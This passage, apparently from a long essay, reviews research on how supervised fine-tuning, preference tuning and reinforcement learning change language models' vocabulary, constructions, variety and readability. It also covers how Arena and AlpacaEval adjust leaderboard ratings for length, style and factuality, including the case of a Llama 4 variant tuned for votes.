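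These are strong objections to the hypothesis as a claim about all post-training. They apply less to coherence, relevance and style, because the best examples come from tasks with checkable answers rather than from preference tuning. Lambert himself describes preference tuning as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He disagrees with the skeptics mainly about whether style is trivial.

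As evidence that it is not, he points out that a new telling of familiar material can become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did. He also thinks the Llama 3 Instruct models were popular because they were more succinct and clever than their competitors, so a style people like need not be wordy. But he acknowledges that many developers overdid it, producing wordy models whose scores on automatic chat tests did not carry over to real use.

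The two Tülu 3 answers about RLHF that Lambert gives as an example differ in substance as well as in length and format. The SFT version lists preferences between actions as one possible kind of feedback but never explains how a model learns from them. The DPO version explains that the system compares pairs of actions or outcomes and infers a reward function from the choices. This is probably the most relevant sentence in either answer for someone who asked what RLHF is.

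The layout around that sentence is less helpful. It is the fourth of five numbered points, which begin with human input, a feedback loop and reward shaping and end with two alternative methods. The points are numbered like steps in a sequence, but they mix parts of one process with different ways of carrying it out. This makes the relation between them harder to follow than in the SFT version's four paragraphs, although the list looks more orderly.

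## How the text itself changes across training stages

Lambert compares only one pair of Tülu 3 answers, which isn't enough to show whether preference tuning consistently changes a model's prose in the same way. To find out, researchers have counted words, constructions and repeated phrases in thousands of texts from models at different stages of training. These counts avoid raters' biases, but they don't show whether a change helps the reader, and few researchers have checked that as well.

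### Words that become more frequent

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the vocabulary of the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They took about 9,900 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and had each model continue every abstract from its first half. After GPT-4o removed repetitive loops and chatty comments, a little over 2 million words remained from each model.

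| Word | Base (per million words) | Instruct (per million words) |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000 percent, but the base model's rate of 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in everything it wrote, so the percentage is very unstable. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model kept using the word, which is better explained by staying on topic than by a stylistic habit.

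Most of the list looks like a habit of the Instruct model. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more often than the real authors did in the second halves of their abstracts. The list includes 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of chatbots.

Juzek and Ward suspect that preference tuning, which for Llama 3 means DPO, causes the word overuse. But the Instruct model also went through SFT, safety training and tool-use training, so comparing it with the base model can't isolate the effect of DPO. They argue that none of these other steps is known to cause word overuse, but this doesn't rule them out. SFT is a plausible cause, since its example answers often come from an earlier chatbot. The prompt, an instruction to continue an academic article, also suited the Instruct model better than the base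 model.

### Do raters prefer those words?

To test the link to preferences more directly, Juzek and Ward imitated the rating stage. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and gave each version a score, adding up the following quantity over its words:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{f_I(w)}{f_B(w)} - 1\right)$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_B$ are a word's frequencies in the Instruct and Base texts. They discarded versions that contained notorious chatbot words such as "realm", then picked the 30 abstracts whose highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions were furthest apart in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, and both were nearly the same length. The raters were 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often hire raters there.

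In the 4,039 ratings that Juzek and Ward kept, people chose the version with more of the model's favored words 52.4 percent of the time. This result is unlikely to be due to chance according to a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats all the ratings as independent, and each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between pairs, also gave an estimate of 0.524. Juzek and Ward report that this differs significantly from zero, but it should be compared with 0.5, which would be an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. A gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the evidence for the preference is weaker than the chi-square test suggests.

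The preference also did not grow with the score. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a high-scoring version, so the pairs with that word had by far the widest gaps. In those pairs, people chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put readers off. They noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

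They also excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8 percent), most of whom had failed trick items that told them which button to press. Removing people who click at random is good practice and makes a small preference easier to detect. But the experiment is supposed to represent commercial annotation, and if many raters there are just as careless, their choices dilute the preference. If the ratings missing from the planned 8,000 had all been random, the overall figure would have been about 51.2 percent. However, Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim may treat certain words as a sign of quality. In that case, the excluded participants may have had the strongest preference, and the experiment would have missed it.

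A preference of this size could still have a large effect, because optimization can amplify it many times. The experiment makes it plausible that such amplification changes vocabulary, but doesn't show that this happened in Meta's models.

### Frequency and fit in Mandarin

A word or construction can be frequent without being bad. "Underscore", for example, is a good verb when something needs emphasis. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how often the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") appears and how well it fits its context. Its English counterpart is one of the best-known signs of chatbot prose.

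The study compared 5,285 answers that five commercial models gave to 1,061 Chinese prompts with human text that included online advice, examination answers and student essays.

| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters | Relative to human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.94 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 |
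| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 |

The human figure comes from only 38 occurrences, in answers to different prompts, so it could easily be off by a third. Even an error that large would not close the gap for any of the five models.

To judge whether a use fits its context, Peng and colleagues built a decision tree from linguistic theory. An annotator reads the whole answer and asks the following questions in order:

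1. Does the correction conflict with the facts, attribute a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or disrupt the reader's understanding? If so, it is defective.
2. Do X and Y form a real contrast, with one rejected and the other put in its place?
3. Does anything in the context, apart from the sentence itself, give a reason to reject X?
4. Does the correction settle something that was still open?

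A use that isn't defective is substantive if the answer to each of the last three questions is yes. If any answer is no, the use is optional, meaning correct but unneeded. For example, a writer might say that a computer's bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk. The correction is substantive if the user has just complained that a new CPU didn't help. It is optional if nobody has mentioned the CPU, or if the response has already ruled it out.

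| Classification | Models (307 uses) | People (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional, no reason in the context to reject X | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| Optional, settles nothing new | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Optional, no real contrast | 0.7% | 0% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

In total, 52.8 percent of the models' uses were optional, compared with 33.3 percent of people's. This difference concerns contextual relevance, since an optional use is material the reader didn't need. A grammar check or fact check would miss nearly all of them. The redundant uses typically came about 86 percent of the way through an answer, where a model is often summing up.

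If the same proportions held for each model, optional uses would be about 4 to 15 times as dense as in human text, and substantive uses about 2 to 7 times. The models would therefore make needed corrections, as well as unneeded ones, more often than people do. They may bring up more alternatives in order to reject them, which the decision tree would count as substantive.

The percentages are less certain than they look. With only 33 human uses, the 95 percent confidence interval for people's optional share runs from about 20 to 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the models' text and the researchers audited those labels, but another AI system labeled the human text without that audit. Two people with a background in linguistics independently labeled 100 cases and agreed on 77. The paper calls their agreement moderate but gives a kappa of 0.077, which would be barely above chance. If both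 had used the labels in roughly the proportions in the table, 77 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.55, so 0.077 may be a misprint.

### Reward models and judges that favor the form

Peng and colleagues then tested whether automatic evaluators prefer the construction. They made two edited versions of each answer, one reversing the order ("Y, not X") and one keeping only Y. Even where the correction was optional, three of five reward models scored the original above the reversed version in 68 to 77 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the reversed order. Among pairs with equal scores on every general measure of quality, the first three models still favored the original 73 to 78 percent of the time.

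Two LLM judges also compared the versions, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means a strong preference for the original. When nothing in the context had raised X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original an average score of 0.63 against the version with only Y, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.52. Neither judge preferred the original detectably more when the context did call for the correction.

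The edited sentences may have read less smoothly than the originals, which would explain a general preference for the originals. But a judge that used context should still have favored needed corrections more than unneeded ones.

In one example, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title says the title matters not because he finally won, but because it redeemed more than twenty years of effort. Nobody had claimed that it mattered only because he won, so the sentence didn't need the correction. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

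Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both a judge and the annotator. It could usually identify an unneeded correction when it answered the tree's questions one by one, but such corrections had no visible effect on its verdicts when it compared whole answers. A developer who trains on overall verdicts could therefore reinforce the habit of making unneeded corrections, even if the judge can recognize them.

### Where in training the construction spreads

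Peng and colleagues gave the same prompts to 12 open checkpoints with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much the density of the construction changed at each step, on prompts that both checkpoints answered.

| Model family | Step | Change per 10,000 characters of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Base to SFT | +0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | Base to SFT | +0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | SFT to DPO | +0.154 |
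| OLMo 2 | Base to SFT | +0.077 |
| OLMo 2 | SFT to DPO | +0.124 |
| MiMo | Base to SFT | +0.131 |
| InternLM2 | Base to SFT | +0.165 |

The construction became more frequent at all seven steps. In the two families with a DPO checkpoint, DPO added more than SFT had, about eight times as much in Tülu 3 and 1.6 times as much in OLMo 2. But the changes are tiny. Even the Tülu 3 increase under DPO is only one extra use in about 65,000 characters. Some are also fragile. Excluding answers cut off at the length limit turns OLMo 2's increase at SFT into a decrease. Repetition within a few answers accounts for much of MiMo's density.

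Ten of the 12 open checkpoints stayed below 0.5 uses per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate. The highest reached 1.41, well below the lowest commercial model. Public SFT and DPO recipes thus make models use the construction more, but not nearly as often as commercial models do. The commercial models are newer, and their developers don't publish the training data, so the cause of the remaining difference is unknown.

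The public preference data offer little further explanation. In the Tülu 3 data, the construction appears in 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones, out of about 272,000 pairs. In the OLMo 2 data, it appears in 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones, out of about 377,000 pairs. After adjustment for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios are 0.95 and 1.04, both indistinguishable from no preference. The two results are not independent, because most of the Tülu 3 prompts are also in the OLMo 2 data. DPO may have spread the construction indirectly, for example by teaching a more emphatic style that includes it. Peng and colleagues propose a direct test in which they would edit the construction in the preference pairs, change nothing else, and retrain a model.

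### Less variety after reinforcement learning

Favorite words and constructions make a model's answers more alike, and this similarity can also be measured directly. Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on the Reddit summaries and comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. (The Kirk who led PRISM-X is a different researcher.) They compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one.

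For the test of variety, SFT and RLHF models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. With $O_i$ for the 16 summaries of post $i$, $y_i$ for the first of them and $D$ for a measure of how much a set of texts varies, the two quantities are

$$D_{\text{per input}} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i), \qquad D_{\text{across inputs}} = D(\{y_1, \dots, y_{500}\})$$

Per-input diversity is low when a model keeps giving the same answer to one prompt. Across-input diversity is low when the model writes similar things whatever the prompt, which is closer to what readers mean by a recognizable voice.

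RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, but reduced it much less among summaries of different posts. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Best-of-16 used the same reward model as RLHF, yet its summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as those from SFT. The reward model therefore can't fully explain the loss of variety across posts, so the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

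Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which holds the model closer to the more varied SFT model. This made answers to the same prompt even less varied, although the formula for the ideal tuned model predicts more variety. The researchers don't explain the result, but it is a good reason not to assume that a real PPO run ends near the theoretical optimum.

However, the amount of variety lost can change with the training method. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds a novelty bonus to the reward and reports output diversity 6 to 18 percent higher than with ordinary RLHF in four small Gemma and Llama models. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of single-token predictions and of whole outputs in different ways, so which stage narrows a model more can depend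 on which kind of variety researchers measure.

### Longer, more repetitive and easier to detect?

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, followed 7-billion-parameter Llama models from base to SFT to PPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering Stack Exchange questions. They also ran two detectors of machine-written text. The detection scores below are the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

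| Measure | Base | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1% | 9.4% | 20.6% |
| Share of word sequences that are distinct | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Similarity of meaning between answers | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, instructions | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| GPTZero, instructions | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, questions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GPTZero, questions | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

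Xu and Zubiaga conclude that RLHF improves quality but makes text longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. The evidence on length is clear, since answers became about three times as long after SFT and longer again after PPO. The evidence on repetition is weaker, because three-quarters of the fall in distinct word sequences came at SFT, and the measure doesn't correct for the fact that longer texts reuse more words. Answers were also slightly less similar in meaning after PPO than after SFT. Kirk and colleagues had earlier tested the same publicly released instruction-following models and found no meaningful difference in variety, though they doubted that their measures suited long answers.

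Detection became easier on one task and harder on the other. On instructions, the human texts were experts' answers to biomedical questions, so a detector could have picked up differences in subject and genre. Each test used only 100 human and 100 machine texts. Both detectors also work better on long texts, so some of what looks like a more mechanical style could again be an effect of length.

One example shows the change better than the scores do. When asked what type of soil suits a cactus, the base model answered, "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The SFT model also mentioned drainage, acidity and organic matter. The PPO model repeated nearly all of that, then explained how often to water a cactus and how much sun it needs. Its answer is coherent, but the advice on water and sun is irrelevant to the question.

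### Grammar that doesn't adapt

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can adapt their style when asked. They took 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, speech and scripts. Each model received about 500 words of a text and had to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers then compared how often 66 grammatical and rhetorical features appeared in the models' continuations and in the human authors' own.

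The base versions of Llama 3 used most linguistic features at close to human rates. The Instruct versions, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, moved toward a dense, noun-heavy style, whatever the genre. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. Its vocabulary also shifted, with "tapestry" appearing in 23 percent of its texts and "amidst" in 27 percent.

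Model size made little difference to any of this. A classifier correctly identified the source of a text (a person or one of six models) 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. In most of its mistakes, it confused two sizes of the same model, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct.

A base model's feature rates, averaged over thousands of texts, can be close to human averages even when some of the texts are incoherent. One text from the smaller base model repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times. These results therefore concern style alone and don't show that the base models are better writers. They also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Reinhart and colleagues write that it is impossible to determine the cause more precisely because the tuning of these models is undocumented.

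### When steadiness is a merit

Whether a consistent style is desirable depends on whether the reader wants the same style in every text. In the experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, the prompt asked for a particular style and supplied a long sample of it, so the tuned models failed to follow instructions when they kept to their own style. The sameness that Kirk and colleagues found matters mainly to someone who wants several different summaries to choose from.

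Tuned models' habits can also vary by genre. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted English forms of "not X, but Y" in texts by three sizes of Claude and in human writing of the same genres. In speeches, where the style is grand, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times. In informal questions and answers, where people casually correct themselves, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. An average over all genres would hide both differences. Boggia presents them as suggestive because the human speeches were mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres.

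People who write with language models can also start to write alike. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. This may not matter for a business letter, but researchers who study people's background or mental health through their language would lose information.

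### Copying teachers' phrases without their judgment

Varied wording can also hide uniform content. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) found this in mathematics problems and comments on student essays. They started from two preference-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They trained one version of each by SFT to imitate human-written material, including comments from experienced teachers, and another by DPO on pairs in which the human text was preferred and a model's own text was rejected.

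The table gives the average overlap in word sequences between texts for the Llama versions, where a higher number means more repetition.

| Source | Mathematics problems | Essay comments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| After SFT | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| After DPO | 0.49 | 0.67 |

DPO made the mathematics problems much more varied but the essay comments more repetitive, so preference tuning does not always narrow a model's wording. The effect depends on the task and on what the preference pairs contrast. As the mathematics problems became more varied, fewer were solvable, only 76 percent in Llama's case. The added variety was also limited to wording. Across both post-trained models, 96 percent of the acceptable problems still asked students to compute or construct something, and almost none asked them to analyze someone's reasoning or connect two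 representations.

The SFT models learned the form of good teaching more readily than its purpose. Teachers sometimes ask a question instead of correcting a sentence. Questions appeared in 27 percent of the comments in the training data, but in 41.5 percent of the comments the models wrote after SFT. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as teachers did and relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" Teachers ask that when a student has included something that doesn't belong, but the models often asked it even when everything belonged. Only 75 percent of the models' comments were accurate and relevant enough to pass a basic check.

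DPO did not solve this problem. Its training loss on the essay comments collapsed almost immediately because style alone was enough to tell a teacher's comment from a model's. The model could satisfy the objective without learning when a question is useful, and the kinds of comment it wrote changed little. Pairing a well-placed question with a badly placed one in the same style might provide a better contrast, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this.

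The result shows that an SFT model can also exaggerate the most recognizable feature of its examples. This complicates the usual account, in which imitation preserves human variety and preference tuning removes it. The unneeded Mandarin corrections are similar, because they take the form of a useful device when nothing needs correcting.

### Rival explanations

Comparing stages of training helps to weigh the possible causes of recognizable machine prose. Boggia lists three for the "not X, but Y" figure: the large amount of promotional writing on the web, raters who reward confident phrasing, and a model's writing from left to right without being able to delete a word. Boggia thinks preference tuning is probably the decisive cause and left-to-right writing only an amplifier, but acknowledges having no comparison of base and tuned models.

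The stage comparisons suggest that two of these explanations, left-to-right generation and web text, are incomplete. Base models also generate text from left to right and are trained on the same web pages, yet Llama's base versions stayed close to human grammar, and the Mandarin construction was rarer in base models than in their SFT versions. Web text could still supply a habit that later training selects. For example, tuning might steer a model toward the promotional part of its training data.

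Another possible explanation, raised in an article in Scientific American, is that each model develops something like a personal dialect because words it has already used become more likely to recur. This could explain repetition within a long answer, but it doesn't explain why the same words keep appearing across thousands of answers generated separately.

SFT on text from other models is harder to rule out. Xu and Zubiaga suggest it as one reason their tuned models became easier to detect, since the instruction-following examples used for SFT came from an OpenAI model. It would also fit the rise of the Mandarin construction at SFT. But it would not explain how the first model acquired its habits, for which preference tuning is a reasonable candidate.

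The newest proposal concerns a different complaint, that AI prose has become hard to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include rare word combinations, stacks of three or more nouns, nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject. All nine recent large models they tested used more rare combinations and more of these inanimate subjects than people did. To check whether the content required such wording, they translated each sentence into Japanese and back. Most of the features became less frequent, so simpler wording could have expressed the same content.

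In the Olmo 3 family, these effects grew from the base model to the Instruct model to the Think model, which is trained to reason at length. Clark and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is responsible. A program that checks answers doesn't test whether a person can follow the wording, and length limits reward packing more into fewer words. Training on human preferences tends to lengthen answers, so it is a less likely cause of this compression.

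They tested part of the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to turn structured data into English sentences. Its training rewarded correct sentences and penalized long ones. Without a KL penalty, any length penalty made the model drop the optional "that" in more than 98 percent of cases, while people keep or drop it depending on the context. The preference carried over to other uses of "that" not included in the training, but to unrelated constructions in only one case out of four.

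This shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that such a penalty shaped the commercial models. Few developers publish enough to check, and Clark and colleagues call the wider claim speculation. The Olmo comparison is also imperfect, because the Instruct model's training ends with reinforcement learning too. The proposal also can't explain the dense, noun-heavy style in general, since GPT-4o and Llama 3 Instruct already had it in 2024, and the Llama models showed some of the weakest signs of difficult prose in the newer tests. Clark and colleagues counted features but didn't time any readers, so how much these features hinder comprehension is unknown.

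The trend can reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these difficult features, although the 95 percent intervals overlapped in all but eight.

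## Leaderboards and deployed assistants

Counts of words and constructions show how models' prose has changed, but they don't measure which prose people choose. The best-known public record of such choices is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. On November 22, 2026, its text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

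The models ranked on Arena differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, so a high rank is weak evidence about what preference tuning contributed. Arena is more useful for estimating how much people's choices depend on length and format, and for seeing what happens when developers optimize for votes.

### Ratings with and without style

Arena's ratings use the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, with one strength $a$ per model instead of one score per answer:

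$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(a_A - a_B)$$

A logistic regression estimates the model strengths that best predict the votes, with the same loss used to train a reward model. Arena reports these strengths on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to this formula, for length in tokens and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. (This Li is not the one who led the PrefBERT work.) With $f_k$ for the amount of feature $k$ in an answer, the formula becomes

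$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(a_A - a_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \frac{f_k(A)-f_k(B)}{f_k(A)+f_k(B)}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens give $z = 0.02$ when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but $z = 0.33$ when they have 40 and 20. The regression can separate the effect of length from model strength because the same models are compared on many prompts, and their relative lengths vary. If a model wins more often on the prompts where its answer is longer, the regression attributes that part of its success to length. Stiennon and colleagues had used the same idea for Reddit summaries.

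Suppose model A beats model B 60 percent of the time, with answers of 300 tokens against 200, and that the regression has found a length coefficient of 1. The adjustment then works as follows:

1. A win rate of 60 percent means odds of 1.5 to 1, and $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$.
2. The length difference is $(300-200)/(300+200) = 0.2$, which contributes $1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$.
3. The remaining difference in strength is $0.405 - 0.2 = 0.205$.
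4. Since $\sigma(0.205) = 0.55$, A would win 55 percent of the time at equal length.

On Arena's scale, A's lead falls from 70 points to 36. The same coefficient also predicts A's win rate at other lengths.

| Length of A's answer relative to B's | Predicted win rate for A |
|---|---|
| Half | 47% |
| Equal | 55% |
| One and a half times | 60% |
| Twice | 63% |

With a coefficient of 2, length would explain nearly all of A's lead. The adjusted figure therefore depends heavily on the coefficient. That coefficient is estimated from all models' battles together, even if some models use their extra words better than others.

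On the real votes, Li and colleagues found that length was by far the most important of the four features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Liu (2026) later used style alone to predict individual votes in about 98,000 battles, reaching an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Style thus predicts the winner modestly better than chance, and some of its predictive power may come from good answers that are also long.

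### The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and picks the winners. By 2024, some developers of small open models were reporting scores that rivaled GPT-4's. According to Lambert's Interconnects essay *How RLHF works, part 2*, AlpacaEval added a correction for length because developers could gain so much by making models chattier. LLM judges can favor style in other ways too, and *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that their preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

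Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's choices with a formula much like Arena's. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, it is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\Big)$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $\mathrm{sd}$ is its standard deviation over the prompts, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, which can affect models differently. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an answer three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets little more credit for length than one two standard deviations longer. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers delete the length term and average the resulting predictions over all prompts.

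The formula might predict a 60 percent win rate on a prompt where the answer is one standard deviation longer. Since $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, length contributes about 0.2 if $\phi_m$ is 0.26, and removing that contribution lowers the prediction to 55 percent, as in the Arena example. The main difference is that AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model, while Arena uses one for all models.

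Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by prompting GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or verbose and comparing those answers with its ordinary ones. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9 percent for concise answers to 64.3 percent for verbose ones, even though the same model had written them all. The length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking had no style adjustment at the time, so the judge probably favored length even more than Arena's voters did.

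### What an adjustment may take away

The main objection to these corrections is that length and format can be part of an answer's quality. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which makes the answer longer and can also make it more likely to be right. The regression may then attribute to length some wins that were due to the reasoning. Lambert makes a similar case for layout, which can help readers follow an argument.

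Lambert's essay describes a case where added length seems to have helped. Starling Beta, a preference-tuned version of the chat model OpenChat, ranked ten places above OpenChat on Chatbot Arena. Starling Beta's answers were longer on average, but Lambert thinks raters found the extra length useful. Adjusting for length would have removed some of this gain along with any advantage from padding.

The bias can also run the other way. If stronger models tend to be concise, some short answers win because they are better, so the estimated length coefficient is too small and padding keeps some of its advantage.

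Li and colleagues accept that their analysis is observational and propose randomized trials that deliberately vary length and formatting. In the meantime, they publish the adjusted ranking so that readers can see both effects. This is reasonable, because the raw ranking estimates which model's answers people prefer as written, and the adjusted one estimates which they would prefer if length and layout were equal. Neither ranking isolates coherence or relevance. A shorter answer may win after adjustment because it is more accurate, and a model that pads its answers with irrelevant material may still have a high adjusted score for other reasons.

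Four features also leave out much of what people mean by style. In April 2025, Arena added two more, the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which another language model classified from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except the mildly negative one. Even very negative answers beat them 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to insult them. The researchers again warn that a cheerful tone may go along with better answers. A similar public ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), adjusts for length, markdown and loading time, which can affect votes even though it isn't part of the text.

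### Arena in late 2026

Arena still publishes rankings both with and without style control, and its public dataset includes both versions for text, vision, search and document tasks. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model instead of style control, because style had different effects on search answers. Style control therefore appears to be the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two more corrections, one for a tendency to favor the model on the left and one for an advantage held by models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of a conversation.

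Small corrections matter because the leading models' scores are close. On November 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1,527 points, and Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. The leader's expected win rate was 55 percent against Muse Spark 1.2 and 51 percent against the second-place model, which was 7 points behind. The length difference in the worked example accounted for 35 points, enough to move a model from fifteenth place to first.

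Since July 2026, users have also been able to choose a ranking that accounts for factual errors. It is off by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that this ranking, like style control, addresses the worry that good presentation can lead people to prefer a wrong answer. Style control estimates the influence of presentation, while the new ranking is based on detecting the errors directly. In announcing it, Arena wrote that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because clear formatting and good prose are part of communicating well.

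The factuality system extracts the claims from both answers in a battle and has search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. Ratings then minimize a weighted combination of two Bradley–Terry losses:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

A small further penalty keeps the estimates stable. With the default weight of $w = 0.25$, votes still count for more than facts.

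After checking more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between its preference and factuality scores. As Arena gave factuality more weight, the scores of OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed flat, while those of Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed flat. Muse Spark 1.1 and ERNIE 5.1 dropped sharply. The answers people prefer are therefore often not the most accurate, which was also the case in the experiments on assertive tone and misleading arguments.

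This correction doesn't measure contextual relevance and could sometimes reward padding. An answer with four true claims and one false one has an average of 0.8. Adding five true but irrelevant claims raises the average to 0.9. Voters may penalize the padding, but only if they notice and mind it.

### A Llama 4 model made for Arena

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which differed from the version people could download. Arena wrote in a statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened its rules.

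Voters liked the downloadable version much less. In the November 2026 ranking it is 260th, below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released nine months before it. Tone seems to explain part of the experimental version's success, since it was one of the models that dropped when Arena adjusted for sentiment and emojis.

The episode shows that a developer can tune a model for votes and gain a rank that its released model doesn't match. Arena's statement doesn't describe how Meta customized the model, so it is unclear which of coherence, relevance and style changed. The gain could include better answers as well as a livelier style.

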